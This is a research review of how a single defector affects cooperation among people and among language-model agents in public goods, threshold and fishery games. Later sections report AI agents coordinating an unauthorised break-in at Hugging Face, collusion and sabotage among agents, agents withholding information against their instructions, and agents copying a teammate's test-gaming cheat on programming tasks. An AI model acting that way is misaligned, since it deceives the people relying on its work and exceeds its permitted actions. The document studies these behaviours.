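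Two differences in design could explain much of the disagreement. In the reshuffled groups, Ben meets three new people every round and may keep giving less for several rounds. Suri and Watts therefore object that "distance" in such data mixes influence between people with the persistence of each person's own habits. In a fixed network, Ben keeps reacting to the same five neighbours, most of whom are ordinary players, and he can take advantage of the generous ones. People next to two fully contributing programs gave less than people next to one, so clustering the contributors weakened the effect it was meant to have. A cluster of free-riders would not have this problem.

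The studies also differ in their ability to detect a small effect. If each person passes on about a fifth of a change, a second person should pass on about a fifth of that fifth, or 0.04 tokens for each token of the original change. Fowler and Christakis could look for an effect of that size in 8,316 linked pairs of observations. Suri and Watts compared averages from a few dozen games that varied widely, and could easily have missed it.

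*Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network* (Liu, Safin and colleagues, 2015) removed most of these complications by using a chain. A program posing as a person played a two-player game with a first student and gave either 1 or 9 of its 10 tokens. That student then played with a second student, who went on to play with someone else. The program's contributions differed by 8 tokens between the two conditions. The first students' next contributions differed by 1.9 tokens, and the second students' by 0.3. The 0.3-token difference was not statistically significant, but a difference that small was very unlikely to reach significance with 31 students in each condition. If the second students had responded to the first students as strongly as the first students responded to the program, the difference would have been about 0.5 tokens.

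The same multiplication casts doubt on the third step. Multiplying 0.18, the estimate for the game with punishment, across three links gives about 0.006, but Fowler and Christakis report ten times as much. Their sessions had about 24 players, so after three rounds most players were connected directly or indirectly, and general differences in generosity between sessions might look like influence. However, *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (Bond, 2019) also found that cooperation spread further when punishment was cheap and strong. Influence on direct partners is well established, a small effect one step further is likely, and anything beyond that is uncertain.

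### How large is the induced loss?

Fowler and Christakis estimate that each extra token a player gives in the first round leads other people to give three more tokens over the rest of the game, 1.8 of them from direct partners. By the same reasoning, each token withheld would lead others to give three fewer. That probably overstates the effect of a typical free-rider. The method estimates what people would do if they could give less than 0 or more than 20 tokens, but players who already give nothing cannot give less. A first-round choice also has more time to affect others than a later one.

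The planted programs provide a more cautious estimate. For each token that a fully contributing program gave beyond what a person in its place would have given, the human players in Suri and Watts' networks gave a combined 0.8 to 1.4 extra tokens. If people respond about as much to a free-rider, each token it withholds leads the others to withhold roughly one more in total. The rings with low-return members suggest the same proportion, since the bad apples accounted for 51% of the fall and everyone else for 49%. That split is approximate because the bad apples were also reacting to their neighbours.

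So in games of eight to sixteen rounds, the group seems to lose about as much from other members giving less in response as from the selfish member's own low contributions. The loss from others' responses would be much larger if they were perfect matchers. Five perfect matchers playing ten rounds with one planted program would change their total giving by two to three tokens for each token of difference in the program's contributions.

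Free-riders might do more harm than these figures imply if people respond more strongly to selfishness than to generosity, but the chain experiment doesn't clearly show that they do. Students who met the selfish program cut their contributions from 4.5 tokens to 2.9, while those who met the generous one raised theirs only from 4.3 to 4.8. But contributions usually fall between rounds. If they would have fallen by half a token without either program, the selfish program lowered giving by about 1.1 tokens and the generous one raised it by about 1.

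## Do language-model agents cooperate conditionally?

Some language-model agents cooperate conditionally, while others behave the same way whatever their partners do. The most common test, self-play, can't distinguish the two because it puts a copy of the same model in every seat. Four agents that match one another's contributions and four agents that always give 20 tokens can produce identical records, but only the matchers would cut back if a defector joined. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to change the incentives or the partners' behaviour and see whether the agents' contributions change.

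### A near-fixed fair share

Huynh and colleagues changed both in their threshold game, where an equal share of the 120-unit target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. In self-play, they varied the risk of losing everything after a missed target from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, with ten games per model at each step.

When that risk is below 50%, the players earn most on average if nobody contributes, and when it is above 50%, they earn most if the fund reaches exactly 120. In the original experiment, half of the human groups reached the target at a 90% risk, and none did at 10%. Four of the five models gave about 20 units at every risk above zero, and the fifth, Grok 4.20, usually gave far more. Only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped contributing at zero risk, where a contribution protects nothing.

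| Model | Units given in self-play, no risk | Units given in self-play, 10% or 90% risk | Units given beside five free-riders | Units given beside five maximum givers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

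The instructions might have encouraged this, since they called the fund a "climate account" and never gave the players a goal of their own. Neutral wording changed little. When Huynh and colleagues told players that only their own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave almost nothing at zero risk but still gave about 20 units at both 10% and 90%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna then gave more at 90% than at 10%, with contributions of 20.1 and 7.7 units. A very cautious player might pay 20 units to escape even a 10% chance of losing everything, so the contributions at zero risk are better evidence of habit than those at 10%. In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which of two plans paid more at a given risk and then contributed the same amount anyway, so ignorance doesn't explain the flat contributions.

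The last two columns of the table come from games in which one model played with five scripted partners. A lone player can't bring the fund to 120 if the partners never give, and the fund reaches 120 without the player's help if they always give 4 units a round. The most profitable contribution is therefore zero in both cases, but no model gave zero. Across 1,000 games with four kinds of scripted partner, the models played perfectly in only 186, and in all 186 the best play happened to be the fair share.

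The models did react to their partners, though. For all of them except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the risk and its interaction with partner type explained 5% at most. But only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly gave more when its partners did, as a conditional cooperator would. Qwen3-235B gave the most when its partners gave nothing, and GPT-5.6 Luna gave the least when its partners were the most generous.

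Gemini's totals show that a habit can look like a response to partners' behavior. Gemini gave roughly its usual 2 units a round beside either five free-riders or five maximum givers, and stopped once the outcome was certain. With five free-riders, the fund would hold 12 units after six rounds at that rate, and even maximum contributions by everyone in the last four rounds would bring it only to 108, short of the 120 needed. With five maximum givers, the fund passes 120 in the sixth round. Gemini seems to have responded to whether its contribution could still matter, and hardly at all to how well its partners behaved.

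Reciprocity is hard to test for in a threshold game, because generous partners make a player's own contribution unnecessary. The ordinary public goods game doesn't have this problem.

### Contributions that don't decline

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran ten rounds of the standard four-player public goods game on six models of the Qwen 2.5 family. These models date from 2024 and are small, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Among the people Teo compared them with, who had played the same game in St. Gallen, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose slightly at every size, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24.

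Teo also used the strategy method, asking models how much they would contribute at each level of contribution by the others. For each extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.12 to 0.23 tokens more, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its replies. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, compared with 0.425 for the average student in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment.

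Teo concludes that the larger model has a conditional response but doesn't apply it from round to round, and instead gives an amount that it associates with this type of game. The rising contributions are weak evidence for that, because conditional cooperators can also produce them. Suppose four agents each give 5 tokens plus 0.57 times the others' average contribution in the previous round. If they start at 10 tokens, they give 10.7 in the next round and climb towards 11.6, even though each agent responds to the others in every round. Agents with more generous schedules than most people's can therefore respond as strongly as people do without causing a decline.

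The 32-billion-parameter model almost always kept giving its usual amount even when Teo pointed out the final round, which is better evidence for fixed play. That result may not extend to stronger models. Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso (2026) in which 25 models switched to defecting in the last round of games with a known end.

### Agents that respond to the record

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how much of the past an agent could see. They tested seven open models (models that anyone can download and run), all from 2025 or earlier and several of them small. Copies of one model played four kinds of game for up to 500 rounds, with between 0 and 80 past rounds visible. The researchers told the agents to aim for long-term rewards and that each round was 99% likely to be followed by another. In the three-player public goods game, the agents contributed in the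 following percentages of cases:

| Model | No history | Last 2 rounds | Last 10 rounds | Last 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8 | 74 | 75 | 53 |
| Mistral-7B | 66 | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 4 | 83 | 63 | 46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | 44 | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 75 | 23 | 4 |

Six of the seven models gave little without a record of earlier rounds and much more with a short one. A longer record then reduced cooperation in most of them. Across all four games, it did so in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. Liu and colleagues think this happens because an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and a longer record shows the agents both for more rounds. If an agent sees only two rounds, the defection and the retaliation soon drop out of its record.

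To test whether the length of the record or its content had reduced cooperation, one experiment kept 80 rounds visible in a two-player trust game but replaced all except the most recent two with an invented history of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered considerably in all five models tested, so the agents were responding to the record's content. However, the invented history changed the agent's own past moves as well as its partner's, so the agents may have been continuing what looked like their own pattern. A test of reciprocity would need to change only the partner's moves.

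Results from mixed groups suggest that the response can spread. Three-player groups did worse when Liu and colleagues replaced agents that saw two rounds with agents that saw 80. The agents that saw two rounds were more forgiving. For example, a GPT-OSS-20B agent that saw two rounds contributed 33 percentage points more often than its two partners that saw 80.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people by repeating a large human experiment. Hundreds of players in a network each chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. Two neighbours who cooperated earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, who got nothing, and two defectors got nothing. Nine open models produced very different levels of cooperation. The researchers used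 Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average was closest to the human one. Its cooperation also fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people.

The averages are similar partly because of how the model was chosen. The agents' responses to their neighbours are more informative, because the model wasn't chosen for those. In most conditions, an agent's chance of cooperating depended on how many of its neighbours had just cooperated, often more steeply than in people. In one network, though, agents that had just defected were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did. The payoffs may explain this. Defecting earns an extra 3 points from each cooperating neighbour and nothing extra from a defecting one, so the temptation to defect grows with the number of cooperators. The agents also saw their neighbours' earnings, and some may have copied whoever was earning the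 most.

An earlier comparison of three 2024 models is harder to interpret. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played a three-player public goods game in English and Vietnamese. Contributions started at roughly 40% to 60% and fell over ten rounds, faster in Vietnamese. The decline resembles the human one but may not be evidence of conditional cooperation, because the researchers had given the agents cooperative or selfish personalities and told them when the game would end. An agent with a selfish personality would give little whatever the others did, and any agent might give less because the end was near.

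### Does reasoning make models selfish?

A reasoning model is an LLM trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether reasoning makes a model less cooperative. Their agents played a single round of a four-player public goods game, in which each could contribute either 100 points or nothing to a pot that the experimenters doubled. They compared each of four models with its reasoning counterpart from the same company, running 100 trials per model.

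| Company | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version) | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking) | 99% | 93% |

Models from the same company can differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o work through a set number of reasoning steps. With 15 steps, its contribution rate dropped from 96% to 33%. But the steps, which GPT-4o had generated from the original instructions, weren't neutral. One list ended with a reminder to ensure self-interest.

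Li and Shirado ran a ten-round version of their experiment in which groups of four mixed GPT-4o and o1 agents in every proportion, with 100 runs of each. Groups of four GPT-4o agents kept contributing at a very high rate and gained an average of 3,932 points out of a possible 4,000. Groups of four o1 agents contributed about 20% of the time and gained an average of 740. In mixed groups, the GPT-4o agents started with a high contribution rate that declined over the rounds, and it declined further when more of their partners were o1 agents. The o1 agents contributed more over time. In groups with two of each, the overall contribution rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%, so GPT-4o's decline outweighed o1's increase.

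GPT-4o reduced its contributions only in groups that contained o1, which is clear evidence of conditional behaviour. The reason is uncertain because the agents learned both how many others had contributed and how much they themselves had earned. GPT-4o could have been matching its partners or reacting to its own low earnings.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models free-ride more in public goods games. But these models are now old, and one of Li and Shirado's four pairs already showed only a small difference. Liu and colleagues found that written reasoning often made cooperation more fragile. In one game with 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it gave only its decision, but cooperated 6.9% of the time when it had to write out its reasoning first. That was the model's worst case, and in the public goods game above it contributed every time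 with written reasoning.

What a model reasons about seems to matter more than whether it reasons. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its contributions in that game rose from 50% to nearly 100%, and it also cooperated more in the other three games. Since 98% of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, the training may have taught the model to cooperate as much as to think ahead.

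*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested eight models from 2025. Ten agents each held some pieces of information and needed pieces from others to complete tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing, since they kept whatever they shared, and the researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's revenue. Copies of o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked and always shared. The weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. All three are reasoning models. Across the eight models, general ability had no significant relationship with performance.

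An agent gains nothing by withholding information here, so withholding isn't defection as it would be in a public goods game. An agent might also fail to share through incompetence. To distinguish incompetence from deliberate withholding, Yadav and colleagues first automated the answers to requests, leaving the agents to ask for information and submit tasks. Then they automated the requests, leaving the agents to decide whether to share.

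| Model | Normal game | Answers automated | Requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 95% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% |

The three OpenAI models did well when they didn't have to share and badly when sharing was their main job. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld information, and report that many of the agents' private notes contained explicit decisions to do so. The evidence is weaker for o3-mini. In the normal game, the number of truthful answers it sent was 95% of the number of requests it received. Its results collapsed only when automatic requests came in every round, so it may have coped badly with the volume. A small bonus for each truthful answer helped the models that had withheld information, which suggests that they gave weight to their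 own payoffs despite the instruction to serve the group.

Reasoning sharply lowered cooperation in several models from 2024 and early 2025, but it does not always have this effect. More recent models also differ widely. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five frontier models in seven settings where they could help or harm other agents. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most apparent concern for others, and showed more when helping meant giving up less. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both favoured agents from their own model family. An agent's willingness to help can therefore depend on its partner's model family as well as its partner's past behaviour.

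### Agents that gave up their own success

The strongest examples of unselfish behaviour come from a real incident rather than a designed game. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on separate cybersecurity tasks when some of them built an unauthorised message board and used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on their work.

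Henry's *Sacrifice Rational* (2026) reports that, according to the investigators, most agents shared information even when doing so had no clear benefit for their own task. Henry adds that METR looked for free-riding and found none. A few agents went further and ended their own runs early to obtain information that only the others could use. At least one of them hesitated first, and i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that other agents repeatedly urged it to go ahead until it did.

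One possible explanation is that the agents were trained with team rewards. If each agent's reward during training is the number of teammates who succeed, an agent that gives up its own success to enable two others to succeed raises everybody's reward by one, so training would reinforce the sacrifice. The habit could then persist in a test where agents no longer share rewards. The post *reward sacrifice in the hugging face incident may generalize* proposes this explanation, and notes that OpenAI trains agents to work together and has attributed some unauthorised collaboration to that training. A reply to the post suggests instead that the agents were obeying instructions they found on the board. Each explanation fits some of the cases. Recruiters pressed some agents into their sacrifices, while another agent weighed the benefit to the group against the risk to its own score and pulled out.

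Not all agents are this generous. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents. The cooperation on the message board also wasn't good for anyone outside the group. Nobody placed a free-rider among those agents, so the incident doesn't show whether they would have kept sharing with one.

### What one defector would do to each kind of group

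How much the other agents withdraw depends on how strongly they respond. Take a four-player public goods game in which each agent gives a fixed amount plus *s* tokens for every token that the others give on average. If a permanent defector replaces one of the four and *s* is below 1, the other three agents' contributions settle at this fraction of the level without a defector:

> fraction remaining = (1 − *s*) / (1 − 2*s*/3)

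| Agent | Response *s* | Giving that remains among the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed contributor | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.18 | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.27 | 89% |
| Average student in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment | 0.425 | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.57 | 69% |

The Qwen rows use Teo's middle setting for randomness. They also assume that the agents act in play as they answered in the strategy method, which Teo doubts. If Teo is right, even the largest of these models would withdraw less than the table implies. The evidence that GPT-4o withdraws is stronger, because it did so in actual play. The models whose cooperation collapsed with a long record are also vulnerable, and an early defection could harm their groups long after the defector had started to cooperate.

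Agents with fixed habits don't withdraw cooperation when one member defects, but their group can still fail. In a threshold game, the group misses its target if one member gives nothing and the others give exactly their fair share. If the other five each gave 35 units, close to Grok 4.20's average in self-play, the group would reach the target, but they would give 55 units more than necessary. The defector would keep all 40 of its units, and the others would keep 5 each.

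## What does one defecting agent do to a group of AI agents?

One uncooperative agent can destroy a resource that a group of AI agents would otherwise have sustained. But that agent's own harvest, or its failure to pay, is usually enough to explain the collapse. There is much less evidence that the other agents became less cooperative.

### A greedy newcomer

In GovSim, agents share a lake of fish for 12 months. Each agent has instructions to maximise its own income over the long run. Every month, the agents privately choose how much to catch. If they ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, one unit at a time. The agents then see and discuss what each one took, and the remaining stock doubles. A run counts as a survival if the stock lasts all 12 months.

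In the original 2024 tests, most models failed to sustain the resource even without a defector. GPT-4o did best, but it succeeded in only 8 of 15 runs. Many models emptied the resource in the first month. Much of this failure looks like miscalculation rather than defection. When Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink, groups survived four months longer on average.

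In the newcomer test, four GPT-4o agents managed the resource alone for three months before a fifth arrived. The newcomer was told to make money, be willing to break rules, and not care whether any fish were left.

| Setting | Runs survived, no newcomer | Runs survived, newcomer | Average months, no newcomer | Average months, newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
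| Pasture | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| River | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 9.2 | 3.4 |

The overall survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, a difference of three runs. The newcomer can't be responsible for all of the lost time, because an average of 3.4 months means that at least one river run ended by month three, before the newcomer had harvested anything. The four residents also had new instructions that told them to care about their village, so the newcomer wasn't the only change.

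In the fishery, the newcomer made the catches less equal but did not visibly reduce the total. The average catch per agent was 81 tons, compared with 71 for GPT-4o without a newcomer. (Piatti and colleagues compare the 81 tons with 109, but that figure matches GPT-4-turbo's result.) In two examples, the group changed the newcomer's behavior rather than the reverse. In one, the newcomer had just taken 40 of the 80 tons caught that month, and when a resident objected, it offered to discuss a more balanced plan. In the other, the newcomer's catch fell after its first month.

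### One uncooperative agent in four

In November 2025, Kulshreshtha and colleagues ran a harsher test in GovSim by making one agent in each group of four uncooperative. That agent followed a round-by-round plan that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and kept revising. The results with a defector are averages over six kinds of uncooperative behaviour. "Over-use" is the share of harvests that exceeded the sustainable limit.

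| Model | Survived 12 rounds, no defector | Survived 12 rounds, one defector | Average rounds, no defector | Average rounds, one defector | Over-use, no defector | Over-use, one defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 0% | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8% | 63% |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 20% | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24% | 31% |
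| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 0% | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43% | 80% |

Only the two GPT models fit the paper's summary, which contrasts perfectly stable cooperative groups with rapid collapse once an agent turns uncooperative. The result for Llama 3.1 405B is nearly as clear. Groups of the other three models failed in most or all of their runs even without a defector, so their results show little about how a defector affects survival. One of the three, Mistral 7B, emptied the resource in the first round with or without a defector.

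The damage also depended on how the defecting agent behaved. In the fishery with GPT-4.1-mini, the stock collapsed fastest when the agent took as much as it could, or grabbed a large share early to leave the others with less. The stock lasted longer when the agent made threats or engaged in panic buying. In a typical threat, the agent said it would take 25 units every month and empty the lake if anyone objected. The stock lasted longer still when the agent lied about its intentions while overfishing, and longest when it punished others for taking too much.

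It is reasonable to count the punisher as uncooperative. In the plan that Kulshreshtha and colleagues print, the agent announces a limit of 8 units each and takes 40 every round once anyone exceeds it. A group of four can sustainably take 12.5 units each from a full lake. The cooperative GPT groups took an average of 10, so an ordinary cooperator would have broken the punisher's limit in the first round.

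A skilful defector did far more damage than a crude one. Kulshreshtha and colleagues combined survival, earnings, equality and over-use into a single health score, which was 100 for cooperative GPT-4.1-mini groups. The score fell to 51 when the uncooperative agent followed a single unchecked plan, and to 16 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could choose among several plans and revise the best one during play. In their 2026 version, they also report that LLM-based defences detected some uncooperative behaviours but largely missed others.

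### What one agent can do by itself

Suppose four agents share a full stock of 100 units. Three each take a quarter of what the group could harvest without shrinking the stock, and they reduce their catch as the stock falls. The fourth defects by taking 30 units every round, and the others neither retaliate nor copy it.

| Round | Stock at the start | Three cooperators take | Defector takes | Left after the harvest | Stock after doubling |
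|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 37.5 | 30 | 32.5 | 65 |
| 2 | 65 | 24.4 | 30 | 10.6 | 21.3 |
| 3 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |

The resource is gone in the third round, although three of the four agents never take more than their share. GovSim uses whole units, which makes the stocks 68 and 28 instead of 65 and 21 but doesn't delay the collapse. If the defector takes 20 units a round, the stock collapses in the fifth round. If it takes 15, only 2.5 above a fair share, the stock collapses in the eighth. The GPT groups with a defector lasted five or six rounds on average, so an agent taking somewhat under 20 units a round could produce the same result on its own.

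The defector also does badly, ending with about 73 units instead of the 150 each agent would have had if all four had cooperated for 12 rounds. The three cooperators end with about 23 each.

The other agents could save the lake only by catching less to offset the defector's catch. If they cut their catch to 6.7 units each, the total harvest would stay at 50 and the stock would return to 100 every round. Each would earn 80 units over 12 rounds, much better than 23, but the defector would earn 360. Agents that repeat last round's catch without adjusting to the smaller stock would empty the lake in the second round.

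### Did the other agents change?

Kulshreshtha and colleagues report over-use only for the whole group, but their figures allow a rough estimate for the other three agents. The defector makes a quarter of the group's harvests, so it can account for at most 25 percentage points of over-use. It could therefore account for all of the 17% over-use in the GPT-5-mini groups. Over-use in the GPT-4.1-mini groups was 34%, so at least about one in eight of the other agents' harvests must have been excessive. In the Llama 3.1 405B groups, at least half of the other agents' harvests were excessive, compared with 8% of all harvests when there was no defector.

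The most over-use a lone defector could account for may be below 25%, in which case the others overharvested even more. The over-use calculation seems to have included something besides harvests in the total number of actions, because some figures in the original GovSim paper would otherwise be impossible. If only harvests counted, five agents that emptied the lake in the first month could only score a multiple of 20%, yet Claude 3 Haiku scored 35.7% in every fishery run.

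The other agents often took more than was sustainable, but they didn't necessarily become greedier. An agent that takes 10 units from a full lake is below its limit of 12.5. If a defector drives the stock down to 65, the limit drops to 8.1, and the same 10 units count as over-use. In a run that lasts three or four rounds, a fixed catch could put every harvest after the first over the limit, which could explain even the Llama result.

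An experiment could separate the two by having disease, rather than a defector, remove the same amount of fish in some runs. If the agents took more after a theft than after an equal loss to disease, they would be reacting to the defector's behaviour and not just to the state of the lake. For now, GPT-4o's falling contributions beside o1 agents in the public goods game are better evidence of withdrawal than the fishery results.

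### One missed payment

In the threshold game, a group can fail because an agent stops giving in the final round, when the others have no time to react. Huynh and colleagues tested every pair of their five models in groups of six, with one to five agents running one model and the rest running the other, at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. The defector was Qwen3-235B, which usually gave its fair share of 2 units for nine rounds and then stopped. When the fund entered the final round exactly one round of fair shares short of the target, Qwen3-235B gave nothing in 92% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

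Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target every time. Replacing one agent with Qwen3-235B cut the success rate to 11 games out of 30, because the other five gave exactly their fair share, which left nothing extra to cover a shortfall.

Across all the pairings, 323 of the 600 mixed groups containing Qwen3-235B failed. Huynh and colleagues calculate that 92% of those groups would have succeeded if Qwen3-235B had given 2 units wherever it gave nothing in the last round. This calculation holds every other recorded move fixed, which is reasonable because no agent can respond to a change in the final round.

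Stopping at that point isn't strictly defection, because it lowers the agent's expected earnings. An agent that has given 18 units and adds the decisive 2 keeps 20 for certain. If it withholds them, it has 22 but may lose everything, so it can expect only 19.8 at a 10% risk, 11 at 50% and 2.2 at 90%. Qwen3-235B also stopped about as often when the others' fair shares were already enough, so it seems to have been responding to the round number rather than the state of the fund.

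Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents could still reach the target with the same partner because they gave slightly more than they had to. In self-play, each Claude agent gave an average of 20.9 units. Five such agents and one that gives 18 would put 122.5 units into the fund, just above the target of 120.

One Grok 4.20 agent, which gave far more, enabled five Qwen3-235B agents to succeed in most games. But a very generous partner also leads some agents to give less. When grouped with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from the start and gave only 10.5 units, about half its usual amount. Claude and Gemini also gave less than a fair share, mainly because the fund filled early and they stopped giving.

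### Which agent would others copy?

Low contributors can also become more common without any agent changing how it plays, if the people who run the agents replace low earners with copies of higher earners. Huynh and colleagues simulated this using the earnings from their games. In each step, a randomly chosen agent compares its average earnings with another agent's. The more the other agent earns, the more likely the first is to switch to its model.

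Within a single group, the agent that gives less always has higher expected earnings, unless failure is certain to wipe out everyone's savings. All members share the same fund and the same risk, so they differ only in what they kept. Suppose the risk is 90% and one agent makes the group fail by giving 18 units. This greatly lowers everyone's expected earnings, including its own, but its expected earnings are still 2.2 units, compared with 2.0 for a groupmate that gave 20.

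When the whole population was one group of six, imitation therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which gave the least relative to its groupmates. At 90% risk, the resulting groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with the 76% expected from picking a model at random.

In a population of 30 agents playing in random groups of six, imitation favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at risks of 50% and 90%. A simplified calculation shows why. It assumes that a population of Gemini agents contains one Qwen3-235B agent, whose group succeeds in 11 of 30 games at every level of risk. The Qwen agent gives 20 units when its group succeeds and 18 when the group fails, while Gemini agents always give 20.

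| Risk after missing the target | Qwen3-235B agent expects | Gemini agent expects, one group of six | Gemini agent expects, population of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.9 | 18.7 | 19.8 |
| 50% | 14.3 | 13.7 | 18.9 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 8.6 | 18.0 |

In the single group, Qwen3-235B's missed payments hurt every Gemini agent. In the larger population, a Gemini agent meets Qwen3-235B in only about one game in six and earns a safe 20 units in the rest, while Qwen3-235B causes every group it joins to fail. When failure brings a large loss, Qwen3-235B therefore falls behind the agents in other groups. At a 10% risk, the loss is so small that Qwen3-235B stays slightly ahead, and the full simulation also favoured it at that risk in both population sizes.

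In the simulation, the switch to Gemini came at a population of only seven or eight agents. An operator who ranks agents only against their own groupmates could therefore end up keeping the one that makes groups fail. Comparing agents across many groups would expose it if groups lose a lot when they fail. The winners stayed the same in larger populations and when agents responded more strongly to differences in earnings. They could change when agents responded only weakly, or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the five models.

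## Does rule-breaking spread between AI agents that share work?

Many AI models start cheating when they can read a teammate's successful cheat, although a few resist completely. The best evidence comes from programming teams, where an agent that cheats on a test harms the person who wanted working code but not its teammates. The teammates have no loss to retaliate for and no shared pool to stop contributing to, so if they start cheating too, they are imitating rather than reciprocating.

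### One accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* reports 17 experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, with 20,111 agents in total. Vaid registered the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. The agents worked on problems from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. In Vaid's version, one test expects a wrong answer, so correct code always fails it.

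The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. A cheating agent typically wrote code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' code in the shared record, which labelled anything that passed the visible tests as "accepted". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

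That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the example, because the teams produced their own records. A problem that tempted one agent in the first round is likely to have tempted its teammates too. Vaid later planted the records, which removes this difficulty:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
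| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the commercial models. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

The first cheating agent did most of the damage, and two more added little. An agent stuck on a faulty test can learn a way past it from a single example, however many honest teammates it has. A free-rider in a public goods game, by contrast, has less influence in a larger group. It also teaches the others no new method, since everyone already knows how to keep their tokens. They can learn from it only that someone is keeping tokens and perhaps how much that player gains.

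### Permission or method?

An accepted cheat may spread because agents learn from it how to pass, or because they infer from its acceptance that cheating is allowed. To separate these explanations, Vaid removed parts of the record, including a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests. The results below are all for GPT-5.6 Luna but come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

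| What the agent could see | Cheated |
|---|---|
| No cheat and no sentence about acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| The sentence only | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A cheat, without a label or the sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
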